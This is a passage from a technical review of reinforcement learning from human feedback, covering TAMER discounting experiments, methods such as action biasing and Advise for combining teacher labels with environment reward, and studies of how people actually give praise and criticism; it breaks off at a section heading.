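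To test whether this matters, they took the feedback models of the nineteen mountain-car teachers and used each model's predictions as a learner's only reward, at various discount factors. With γ = 1, all nineteen models led to the worst possible result, a car that failed to reach the top within the limit of 400 steps. With γ = 0.99, eighteen models led to that result. As γ rose, the learners generally collected more predicted praise and did worse at the task. Because the teachers had trained a learner with γ = 0, they might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted one. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each taught a learner that already had its final discount factor, in a maze of 30 squares. Success again fell as γ rose, and the difference was statistically significant between 0 and 0.9 but not between 0 and 0.7. The likely cause is the reward loop, since 35 of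 the 42 resulting models contained a circuit of squares with more praise than criticism.

Part of the trouble was that reaching the goal ended the episode, so the learner could receive no more praise. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) repeated the maze experiment with a learner that returned to the start after reaching the goal and could keep receiving praise. In this version, every discount factor (γ) below 1 worked about equally well. Learners with high discount factors also learned something about the goal itself. When the researchers blocked the shortest path after training, 9 of the 19 successful learners with γ = 0.99 found another route, while none with γ below 0.9 did.

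This success depended on recalculating the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is practical with 30 squares but not in a large task. A version that updated mainly the squares near the learner took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the full calculation. In 2014 Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for applications and left far-sighted learning to research.

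### Eight ways to combine the model with the score

Environment reward and human feedback have opposite weaknesses. The score says little at any one step but is correct by definition, while the teacher's presses say a lot and are sometimes wrong. TAMER learners improve quickly and then tend to level off below what an unaided learner eventually reaches. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to get both the fast start and the better finish. They took Ĥ from a completed TAMER session and tried eight ways of giving it to a learner that also received environment reward, R. In the formulas, β is the weight on the model, and "argmax" means the action with the highest value:

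| Method | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) |
| Extra feature | Gives Ĥ(s,a) to the function that estimates Q as one more input |
| Starting values | Trains Q(s,a) to approximate a multiple of Ĥ(s,a) before learning begins |
| Q augmentation | Uses Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) both to choose actions and to update values |
| Extra action | Adds "do what Ĥ prefers" to the list of available actions |
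| Action biasing | Chooses argmax [Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a)] but updates Q as usual |
| Control sharing | Takes argmax Ĥ(s,a) with probability β and otherwise chooses as usual |
| Potential | Adds a multiple of φ(s) − φ(previous state) to R, where φ(s) is the highest Ĥ in state s |

The maze junction shows how the four methods with a β differ. As before, the table of values gives 2.0 for east and 2.8 for north, the action the learner takes in the next square has a value of 5.0, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.2. Suppose Ĥ is 1 for east, 0 for north and 1 for the action in the next square. β is 1 in every method except control sharing, where it is 0.5 because a β of 1 would mean the model always determined the action.

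| Method | Does the model send the learner east now? | Value of east after one step east |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | No, because 2.8 still beats 2.0 | 2.70 |
| Q augmentation | Yes, because 3.0 beats 2.8 | 2.48 |
| Action biasing | Yes, because 3.0 beats 2.8 | 2.50 |
| Control sharing | On half of its visits | 2.50 |

Without a teacher, a step east would also bring the value to 2.50. Action biasing and control sharing therefore change where the learner goes but not its estimate of the score. Reward shaping doesn't affect the first choice, but once the learner goes east, the stored value mixes points and praise. Q augmentation affects both the choice and the stored value, because the gap in its update equals the ordinary gap plus β[γĤ(s′,a′) − Ĥ(s,a)]. That extra term is the look-ahead advice of Wiewiora and colleagues, with the feedback model as the potential.

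Q augmentation is therefore a form of value shaping, and action biasing and control sharing are forms of policy shaping.

### Mountain car with a typical teacher and the best one

For the 2010 experiment, Knox and Stone returned to mountain car, where the learner loses 1 point per step until the car reaches the top. The learner used SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning. Its update uses the value of the action the learner takes next rather than the best action, and it passes each correction back along the most recent steps. Knox and Stone picked two of the nineteen teachers' models, the best and one near the middle of the ranking. They ran each method at least 30 times for 500 episodes. Where a method needed a weight, they tried four to six and reported the one that worked best.

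Action biasing earned the most reward over the 500 episodes with both models, and control sharing came second. Only these two earned more over the whole run than a TAMER learner that followed the best teacher's model. Reward shaping and Q augmentation did better than SARSA alone. Most of the methods that beat SARSA in the last 100 episodes still had better final scores when SARSA had 1,000 episodes to practise, so the gains didn't come only from learning faster.

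The other four methods did little good or were unreliable. The extra feature left the learner worse off than SARSA alone with either model, and the extra action helped with the best teacher's model but hurt badly with the typical teacher's. Both methods changed the inputs to the value estimates, and Knox and Stone suspect that settings tuned for the original inputs didn't suit the new ones. The potential had the least influence. They took this as a sign that presses carry information mostly about which action is better in a given state and hardly any about which states are better, though the teachers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use the second kind of information.

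Knox and Stone also multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode in reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, leaving about 13% of it after 100 episodes. None of the four weakest methods had a fading weight, which may explain part of their disadvantage. But fading can't explain why reward shaping did worse than action biasing, since both had it. Policy invariant explicit shaping, the 2020 method from the previous section, has the same structure as this fading version of action biasing.

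Whether fading is a drawback depends on the teacher's purpose. Once β is close to zero, environment reward alone determines what the learner does, and a learner whose score ignores the flower bed will go back to walking across it. Knox and Stone intended this, because in their combined methods the score defines good behaviour and the teacher only helps the learner achieve it sooner. Their experiments therefore measure success by the score, which favours methods that leave the estimate of the score intact.

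The learner's starting values also mattered. SARSA alone did best when every action started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where all rewards are negative. Nearly all the combined methods did better with a pessimistic start of about −120. If all three actions start at 0 and the teacher's model steers the car towards the correct one, that action's value might drop to −5 as negative rewards accumulate, while the two untried actions stay at 0 and so appear better. The learner can correct this only by trying the actions the teacher warned against. From a start of −120, a good action's value rises with experience, because a good policy reaches the top in fewer than 120 steps.

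### Cart-pole and the choice of weight

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone repeated the mountain-car test with the four successful methods and added cart-pole, where the learner earns a point for each step the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the feedback model for cart-pole. To count as a full success, a method had to beat both SARSA alone and TAMER alone, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. Action biasing and control sharing did this on both tasks. Q augmentation did so on cart-pole but earned significantly less than either. Reward shaping did not significantly change SARSA's results on cart-pole, even at the best weight tested.

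Across the two tasks, methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they affected the update. Knox and Stone point out that researchers usually justify reward shaping as a way to guide exploration. Shaping does so only indirectly, by altering the learner's values until its choices change. Action biasing guides exploration directly and lets the learner learn the values of its actions from experience.

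The 2010 results used the best weight for each method, which a designer starting on a new task doesn't know. In 2012 Knox and Stone plotted performance across a range of weights to compare how bad the worst weight was, how wide the helpful range was and whether any one weight worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. A designer can choose β for control sharing without knowing how large the Q-values are, because it is a probability. In action biasing, β has to be large enough relative to those values to have an effect, and Knox and Stone later used 100 for mountain car and 200 for cart-pole.

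This evidence is consistent, but it comes from only two small simulated tasks, one learning algorithm and three feedback models. It was enough to make these methods the baseline for later tests of Advise.

### Teaching while the learner practises

In all these comparisons, the teacher had finished before the learner saw any environment reward. A person might instead want to step in partway through, after noticing that the learner has picked up a bad habit. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, with two of the three researchers as teachers. In each of 120 sessions, they taught for ten episodes of a 500-episode run, starting at the beginning, after 20 episodes or after 60.

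Action biasing beat SARSA alone at all three starting points, by a statistically significant margin. Reward shaping also helped at first. Then, within 50 episodes of the teacher's departure, performance collapsed, and it took about 100 episodes to recover. Knox and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting the learner's values into two parts:

Q(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) + Q_Ĥ(s,a)

The first part is the expected environment reward and the second is the expected total of predicted praise. Under reward shaping, both parts have the same discount factor, so updates keep passing predicted praise from one state to the next after the teacher leaves, until it outweighs the environment reward. Action biasing uses the same sum but sets the second part's discount factor to zero, which reduces that part to Ĥ. The collapse therefore fits the later findings on discounting. The size of the weight may also have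 contributed, since the weight chosen was the largest that worked with finished models.

Action biasing also worked with bad models. A few sessions produced a model that would have kept the car looping forever from some starting positions if followed on its own. Learners with these models averaged about 99 to 103 steps per episode, compared with 98 to 104 for learners with sound models.

A weight that simply shrinks after each episode doesn't suit a teacher who may turn up at any time. The influence of Ĥ should grow where the teacher has just been training and fade elsewhere. To arrange this, the program describes the learner's situation with a set of features f₁, f₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1. Each feature measures how close the learner is to one point on a grid laid over the possible states. Every feature has a trace, e₁, e₂ and so on, which records how recently the teacher trained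 the learner near that point. In the 2012 version, each trace rises during teaching by 0.2 times its feature, up to a maximum of 1. At other times the program multiplies all the traces by a number slightly below 1. The weight at any moment is

β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where c is the largest weight the designer allows. The fraction is an average of the traces, in which the points nearest the learner count most. Suppose two features are active, at 0.8 and 0.2, and their traces are 1 and 0.5. The fraction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and with c = 100 the model gets a weight of 90. In a region where the traces have faded to 0.05, it gets a weight of 5, and the learner mostly follows its own values. The 2011 version multiplied the traces by 0.9998 at each step without feedback, which cut the influence to about a tenth over 100 episodes.

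The formula measures how recent the teaching was but not how good it was. Knox and Stone mention an alternative by Sridharan, who set β higher when the model and the learner's own values agreed more often on the best action. This offers some protection against a bad teacher, but it also gives a good teacher the least influence when the learner is badly wrong.

Knox and Stone tested the 2012 version on mountain car and cart-pole, using action biasing and control sharing. Teaching began either at the start or after 20 to 25 episodes of unaided practice. Because each run needed its own teaching session of 8 to 15 minutes, they did only three runs per condition, too few for statistical significance. The teacher was one of the two researchers, who knew the algorithm and so was not a typical user. In every condition, the taught learners got more reward than SARSA alone. The weakest result, for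 control sharing on cart-pole with a late start to teaching, was almost twice SARSA's reward.

Under control sharing, the learner switches abruptly between the model's choices and its own. A live teacher may therefore see good and bad actions within a second of each other and find it hard to give clear feedback. Action biasing shifts the behaviour more gradually.

Teaching from the start gave the most reward over a whole run. A teacher who arrives late still has to decide whether to build on what the learner already knows or erase it and start again. Knox and Stone compared learners over equal numbers of episodes, counted from when teaching began. Those that had practised first did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite receiving fewer episodes of teaching.

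## What happens when feedback is read as a label on the action?

Action biasing and control sharing did best in Knox and Stone's tests, but the designer still had to choose how much each press should count. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tried to remove that choice by treating a press of "right" as a claim that the learner has just taken the best available action. The designer then has to supply only the probability that the teacher's claims are true, which doesn't depend on the size of the task's rewards.

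Griffith and colleagues had two objections to turning feedback into reward. Teachers comment irregularly and make mistakes, so their feedback lacks the potential-based form that keeps reward shaping from changing the optimal policy. There is also no natural reward value for "yes, that's right", and designers had been picking one by hand for each task. Griffith and colleagues agreed with Knox and Stone that feedback works better when it influences the choice of action than when it changes the reward, but they objected that action biasing still converts feedback into a reward or a value first.

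*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) argues that teachers can judge actions more easily than they can assign rewards. Suppose a learner makes a serious mistake and then limits the damage well. A teacher who gives rewards has to keep a running total so that the penalty for the mistake is larger than all the praise for the recovery. A teacher who judges actions can press "wrong" once and "right" for each good step afterwards. In a task like dancing, where the moves matter and the dancer finishes in the same place regardless, the obvious way to read feedback is as a judgment of the moves.

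### From counts to probabilities

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, takes as input a "right" or "wrong" label given after an action, so later accounts in which the teacher recommends an action are mistaken. It describes the teacher with two numbers. Feedback consistency, C, is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy, and L is the probability that the teacher labels a given action at all. For each action a in each state s, the program stores Δ(s,a), the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones.

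Suppose that exactly one action in the state is best, and that it is a. Each "right" for a then had a probability of C, and each "wrong" for a had a probability of 1 − C. For every other action the two probabilities swap. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels so far shows how well they fit the hypothesis that a is best, and the program can do the same for b, c and so on. Most of the factors are common to all the hypotheses and cancel in the comparison, which leaves

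π_F(a) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s,a)

Here π_F is the feedback policy, and ∝ means the program divides by the total so the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction C/(1 − C) is the odds that a label is correct. At C = 0.8 the odds are 4 to 1, so each "right" makes an action four times as likely relative to the others, and each "wrong" makes it a quarter as likely. At C = 0.5 the odds are even and labels have no effect. Below 0.5, the program treats "right" as evidence against the action.

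The learner also has a policy of its own, π_R, based on the environment reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. To get π_R, the program draws a random value for every action many times and counts how often each comes out highest. If east is highest in 300 of 1,000 draws, π_R(east) is 0.3. Both policies now give the probability that an action is the best one, and Advise multiplies them:

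π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Suppose a learner has three actions, and the teacher's labels come to a net total of 2 for a, −1 for b and 0 for c. The factor is the odds raised to the power Δ:

| Action | Δ | π_R | Factor at C = 0.8 | Result | Factor at C = 0.55 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| b | −1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.48 |

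With the more reliable teacher (C = 0.8), two net labels move action a from last place to a clear lead. With the less reliable teacher, action c stays in the lead, and it would take about 14 net labels to have the same effect as two from the more reliable teacher.

Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources if their errors are independent and all actions were equally likely at the start. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) gives the general rule, which also divides by each action's initial probability. The division makes no difference when the initial probabilities are equal, but otherwise omitting it would count the initial belief twice.

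Control sharing instead switches between the two sources. With an even split, it would still choose b 15% of the time in this example, because half of its choices don't use the labels. Griffith and colleagues therefore object that control sharing can never use both sources at once, even with a perfectly chosen split.

The result at C = 0.8 also depends heavily on there being only one best action. If several actions can be good, a label on a carries no information about c. Griffith and colleagues give the probability that an action is good in that case as

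C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This comes to 0.94 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.5 for c. After multiplication by π_R, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.12 and 0.50, so c stays ahead. More praise for a would not change that, because its factor cannot exceed 1 and 0.2 × 1 is still less than 0.5 × 0.5. Under the one-best-action rule, a "right" for one action also counts against all the others, which makes each label more informative.

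### A weight for action biasing

Learners that choose actions with a softmax often divide the action values by a temperature τ (tau), which sets how often they try lower-valued actions. Multiplying the softmax by the feedback policy gives

e^(Q(s,a)/τ) × (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s,a) = e^([Q(s,a) + βΔ(s,a)]/τ), where β = τ ln(C / (1 − C))

The right-hand side is a softmax of Q(s,a) + βΔ(s,a). This is action biasing, with the label count replacing the feedback model Ĥ and a weight β derived from C. At τ = 1, the weight is 0 for C = 0.5, 0.20 for C = 0.55, 1.39 for C = 0.8 and 4.60 for C = 0.99. For these learners, Advise adds a way to calculate the weight from something the designer can observe, rather than a new mechanism. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Griffith and colleagues similarly called action biasing one of the methods closest to theirs in principle and said the advance was the probabilistic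 interpretation of feedback.

The designer still has to match the temperature τ to the scale of the rewards. If a task gave ten times as many points, τ would have to be ten times higher for a label to have the same effect. A softmax probability also isn't the probability that an action is best, so the Bayesian argument for multiplying doesn't strictly apply.

Bayesian Q-learning fits the argument better, because its π_R does estimate that probability. But its estimates become certain too quickly, and Griffith and colleagues corrected this with an exploration setting they tuned by hand, to 0.5 in one game and 0.0001 in the other. The designer therefore has to find a value for this setting as well as for C, the only number Advise needs for the feedback.

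### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher

The first experiments used small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, on a 5 × 5 grid, the learner had to eat two pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, on a 4 × 4 grid, it had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. In both games, the learner gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing and lost 1 for each step. A person marked the best action in every state in advance, and a program used these marks to generate labels at the values of L and C the researchers chose.

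Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, using Bayesian Q-learning throughout. They averaged 500 runs of 300 episodes for each condition. The scores below show the total reward relative to Bayesian Q-learning without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible, so 0 means that the teacher made no difference:

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect labels (L = 1, C = 1) | Frogger, perfect labels | Pac-Man, moderate labels (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Frogger, moderate labels |
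|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise clearly performed best when the teacher labelled every action correctly. With moderate labels, it performed best in Frogger but came third in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues think that action biasing gave the labels too much influence in Pac-Man, and that labels were frequent enough for this to push the learner towards the goal without doing harm.

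In Frogger, the researchers had to limit reward shaping to a bonus of 1 point in a game worth 500, because larger bonuses sent the learner into endless loops when labels were rare or wrong. In Pac-Man they could use a bonus of 100, because the learner only moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost forced it to move on. Looping is a weakness of reward shaping, but because it forced the researchers to use such a small bonus in Frogger, the gap between 0.45 and 0.11 doesn't measure how well the method works with a suitable one.

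Two harsher conditions are harder to interpret because their headings are inconsistent. One had correct but rare labels (L = 0.1, C = 1.0), and the other had labels on every action that were barely better than chance (L = 1.0, C = 0.55). In the final proceedings version, Griffith and colleagues' table puts the first pair of values under "Reduced Consistency" and the second under "Reduced Frequency", but the headings above their learning curves are the other way around. In the table, the Pac-Man scores under "Reduced Consistency" are −0.33 for action biasing, −0.47 for reward shaping, −2.87 for control sharing and −0.01 for Advise. Under "Reduced Frequency", Advise scored highest in both games, with 0.21 in Pac-Man and 0.16 in Frogger.

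The headings are probably correct and the values beneath them swapped. The paper attributes control sharing's collapse to inconsistent labels, and a label that is right 55% of the time carries less than 0.01 bits of information, so a method that gives it full weight mostly follows noise. Whether or not the values are swapped, Advise performed close to or better than the unaided learner in both conditions.

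The other methods kept the settings that had worked best with perfect labels, while Advise received the true value of C. To see how much this mattered, Griffith and colleagues tried different reward sizes for action biasing. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 per label helped at C = 0.8 but made the learner perform far worse than it did without feedback at C = 0.55, where a reward of 0 was best. Under the log-odds formula, a label at C = 0.8 is worth about seven times as much as one at C = 0.55, so no single weight should suit both teachers. Griffith and colleagues write that knowing C would not have helped them set the other methods' parameters, but it would have helped for action biasing with a softmax, because the weight can be calculated from C and τ.

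They also enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars and 33,360 labelled states. Advise still learned faster than the unaided learner over 50,000 episodes, while the other three methods had almost no effect. Those methods raised the weight on an action by 1 after each label and lowered it by 0.001 at every other step. A label therefore lost its influence after about 1,000 steps, and with so many states the learner may not return to the same one before then. The researchers acknowledge that slower fading would have helped, but it would have required tuning the rate again. Advise needed no tuning because its counts don't fade.

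### When the assumed consistency is wrong

With real teachers, the designer has to guess the teacher's consistency, C. Griffith and colleagues tested guesses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.55 with a teacher whose true consistency was 0.8 and who labelled half of the actions. A guess of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. With a guess of 1.0, the learner treated every label as certain and learned faster in both games. This probably worked because the learner visited the same states repeatedly, so correct labels soon outnumbered wrong ones. When labels are rare, an action's only label may be wrong, and a learner that overestimates C will keep following it.

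Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate of C in their full paper, but a value as close to the truth as possible in a shorter version. The second recommendation seems safer given a later test by Erskine and colleagues, who fixed the assumed value at 0.8 in a similar Pac-Man game and varied the true consistency between 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The learner did poorly whenever the assumed and true values differed. At 0.2, the teacher is wrong four times out of five, so a program that uses 0.8 will favour the actions it should avoid. A program given the true value could reverse every label and learn as much as from a good teacher. Erskine and colleagues also had the program estimate C from the labels, which worked well at all four levels but not quite as well as using the correct value.

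### One misconception counted ten times

Griffith and colleagues argue that with enough time, and any C other than 0.5, the labels will contain enough information to identify the best policy. That holds only if the labels' errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues point out in a footnote that a teacher who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that north is the way out and labels it "right" ten times. At C = 0.8 the factor for north is 4¹⁰, or about a million, although the ten labels come from one misconception and deserve little more weight than a single label.

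Late labels cause the same problem. Advise credits each label to the action just taken. It doesn't spread credit over earlier actions as TAMER does, which Griffith and colleagues left for future work. A teacher who is consistently one step late will produce the same wrong labels in the same places, and a lower value of C can't describe that pattern.

The published NeurIPS reviews of *Policy Shaping* describe a teacher who is inconsistent on purpose. An animal trainer who wants a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The authors replied that labels serve to guide exploration, and that once the labels end, the values learned from environment reward will produce the right behaviour. But stopping the labels doesn't lower Δ, so if the trainer has given ten "right" labels for hovering near the chain, it takes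 about ten "wrong" labels to cancel that action's factor of a million.

### A second good answer

One reviewer thought it was too strong to assume that each state has a single best action. The authors replied that a teacher who approves of two actions will still raise both above the bad ones, though more slowly, and that people tend to favour one action even when several are equally good. Their experiments didn't test this, because where a state had several best actions, they subtracted 10 points from the environment reward for all but one so that the games met the assumption.

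"Wrong" labels do more damage here than "right" ones. A teacher who knows only one way through the maze may mark an equally good route as wrong, and each such label divides that route's probability by four. The simulated teacher in Cederborg and colleagues' study made this mistake in Pac-Man by marking moves from a different winning strategy as bad.

C is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy, and π_R estimates which action is best for the environment reward. Multiplying the estimate from the labels by π_R also assumes that both are evidence about the same policy. By this definition of consistency, a teacher who presses "wrong" whenever the learner crosses the flower bed is unreliable, because the shortest route crosses it and earns the highest environment reward.

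How the learner then acts depends on how it represents its own policy. As a Bayesian Q-learner becomes certain of the score, the probability it gives any other route falls towards zero, so it eventually takes the crossing. A softmax learner with a fixed temperature always gives every route some probability. At τ = 1 and C = 0.8, ten net "wrong" labels permanently subtract 13.9 points from the crossing, and the learner will usually take the detour if its score is less than 13.9 points below the crossing's original score. A designer who wants the teacher to be able to overrule the score needs something like the softmax learner, though Griffith and colleagues offer Advise only as a way to reach a high score sooner.

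One reviewer also thought that Δ was itself a value, which would mean that Advise did convert feedback into a value after all. The authors correctly replied that Δ never enters the learner's action values, so bad labels can't corrupt the estimate of the score. But the softmax equation shows that Δ can act just like a bonus when the learner chooses an action. Another objection was that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. This is mistaken, because an unreliable teacher produces a nearly uniform π_F, which leaves π_R almost unchanged.

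The complaint about the quantity of feedback is harder to answer. In the condition with perfect labels, the simulated teacher commented on every action for 300 episodes, which nobody would do by hand. A reviewer suggested that a teacher who knew that much could use demonstrations to give the learner a good policy from the start. The authors pointed out that people often find it easier to criticise than to demonstrate, and may know what to do in only some situations. Another reviewer asked for tests with labels on fewer than 1% of actions, well below the lowest rate in the paper.

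### Labels for states the teacher never saw

Advise needs so many labels partly because it keeps a separate count for every action in every state. Labeling an action "right" in one square of a corridor has no effect on the next square. When the states are camera images or joint angles, the learner may never encounter exactly the same state twice, so nearly every Δ stays at zero.

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replace the table with a neural network that takes the state and estimates, for each action separately, the probability y that it is good. Several actions can be good at once. The network has to learn from labels that are sometimes wrong, so its training makes use of C. If an action is good with probability y, a "right" label has the probability

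yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

and the penalty in training is minus the logarithm of the probability of the label that the teacher gave. Suppose the network puts y at 0.9 and the teacher presses "wrong". Ordinary training would impose a penalty of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. At C = 0.8, a "wrong" label had a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the penalty is only 1.35. However confident the network is, one contrary label can never cost it more than 1.61, which keeps occasional mistakes from distorting its predictions. The program multiplies the estimates by the learner's own policy, as in Advise. It also pulls them gradually towards 0.5 during training, so the teacher's influence fades.

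Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm that earned a point for each step in which its tip was very close to a target. A previously trained network acted as the teacher and stopped giving labels after 10,000 steps. For comparison they used a deep Q-network, a learner that estimates action values with a neural network, both alone and with a TAMER-style feedback model that influenced its choice of action (DQN-TAMER). The figures show the area under the reward curve in millions, averaged over 100 random combinations of settings:

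| Correct labels | Wei and colleagues' method | DQN-TAMER | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 |

Random settings are a fair test because few people would repeat hours of labelling to tune a program. The new method's advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant only with perfect labels. When 60% of labels were correct, DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than the learner with no teacher, while the new method did about as well as that learner. The program was again given the true C, and the teacher's errors were independent, so the experiment did not test two of the original assumptions.

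Language can also carry a judgement from one state to another. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a version of Frogger where the learner sees only the screen image. A network trained on 1,741 examples of people explaining their moves writes advice for each new screen, and a second network uses the screen and the advice to score every action. The program adds these scores to the learner's own, with a weight on each, and applies a softmax, which amounts to multiplying the exponentials of the two weighted scores. The weight on advice reaches zero after about 6,000 episodes. The advised learner found a reasonable policy quickly, while the unaided one struggled for its first 3,000 episodes. When the only rewards were 400 points for the goal and −20 for dying, the unaided learner learned not to move at all.

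### Asking about the doubtful actions

Erskine and colleagues reduce feedback by choosing which actions to ask about. After each episode, their program combines the labels and the learner's experience to compute the probability p that each action the learner took was the best one. An action with p near 0 or 1 needs no feedback. The program asks about the actions with p closest to 1/N, where N is the number of available actions, because p is 1/N when nothing is known about an action.

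The method was tested with four simulated teachers whose consistencies ranged from 0.9 down to 0.3. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the learner chose insulin doses. A virtual adult's blood glucose was in the healthy range for 61% of training time without feedback, 80% with labels on randomly chosen actions, and 89% with labels on actions the learner was uncertain about. The gains for a virtual child and adolescent followed the same order. In a taxi game with many routes to success, using uncertainty to choose which actions to label made almost no difference, perhaps because several actions were equally good and the learner's uncertainty about them didn't matter. The method still uses a table of states.

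### Steering a policy after training

The product rule can take advice from any external policy, not only from a teacher pressing buttons. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) applies it this way to policy-gradient learners, which adjust their policy directly and normally have to choose every action from that policy alone. Its method lets the adviser influence the choice without disrupting the learners' convergence.

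The same formula also follows from a different goal. Suppose a designer has a trained policy π and a score for each action, and wants a new policy with a high average score that stays close to the old one. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old. If λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of divergence, the best compromise is

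π′(a) ∝ π(a) × e^(score(a)/λ)

This is Advise when the score is Δ and λ = 1/ln(C/(1 − C)), which is 0.72 at C = 0.8. A less reliable teacher has a lower C, which raises λ, the penalty for leaving the original policy. Training language models on human preferences uses the same form.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of this kind to make a trained policy fairer to several groups without retraining it. Its fairness measure gives the most weight to the group that has received the least. The best action therefore depends on what each group has received so far, and the network that scores actions needs this history as an input. In the experiments, fairness improved substantially while total reward stayed competitive.

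Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, also steer policies after training and cite Griffith and colleagues for the method, but they average the two policies instead of multiplying them. Their learners play text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels harmful choices such as deception and killing. Classifiers trained on those labels estimate which actions are harmful, and the policy based on their estimates has weight α in the average. At α = 0.5, ethical violations fell from 162 to 100, on a scale where random play scores 100. The learners' share of the available game points also fell, from 29.7% to 15.6%, not far above the 12.0% for random play.

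Averaging explains part of this loss, since at α = 0.5 the learner makes half of its moves without regard to points. Another method in the same comparison subtracted a penalty for predicted harm from the action values during training, which cut violations to 106 and kept 27.7% of the points. Steering after training did better on some individual harms. It cut deception from 142 to 79, while the penalty cut it to 98. Multiplying the two policies instead of averaging them would have let the learner keep favouring high-scoring moves among the harmless ones, but Mujtaba and colleagues didn't test this.

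## What do people mean when they praise, criticise or stay silent?

Every method described so far assumes something about the person giving the feedback. Reward shaping treats praise as a reward for the learner to accumulate, TAMER treats it as a rating that doesn't depend on the learner's skill, and Advise treats it as a label on the action just taken. Studies of people teaching simulated dogs, robots and game characters contradict each of these assumptions to some degree.

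### Praise for what comes next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie was a Q-learner in a kitchen with five objects, and a mistake such as putting the eggs in the oven ended the attempt. The teachers dragged the mouse up or down to send the robot a number between −1 and 1, and they could click on an object to show which object the number was about. They couldn't tell the robot what to do. The program treated every number as ordinary reward, whatever the teacher had clicked on, but the researchers recorded the clicks.

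The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what the robot should do next. The clearest cases were positive messages about an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of the robot. The robot had done nothing with the object, so the message could only mean "use this next". Of the 18 people, 15 sent such messages. A Q-learner credits this praise to its most recent action. If the robot had just put the spoon back on the shelf, praise for the bowl would teach it to repeat that action.

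On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. The robot's progress doesn't explain this, because most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on criticism because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it. Cederborg and colleagues describe a later study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which teachers had a separate button for encouragement. These teachers used the main signal less to encourage, and the learner did better. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, also reports faster learning after the team redesigned the learner around people's teaching habits.

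The teachers also adapted to the robot. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of a session, although the researchers had expected teachers to tire and send fewer. A Q-learner's progress often becomes visible only when it starts a new attempt, and people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Many also stopped clicking on objects after noticing that it made no difference. Seventeen of the 18 teachers taught the task successfully.

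### Payment or message?

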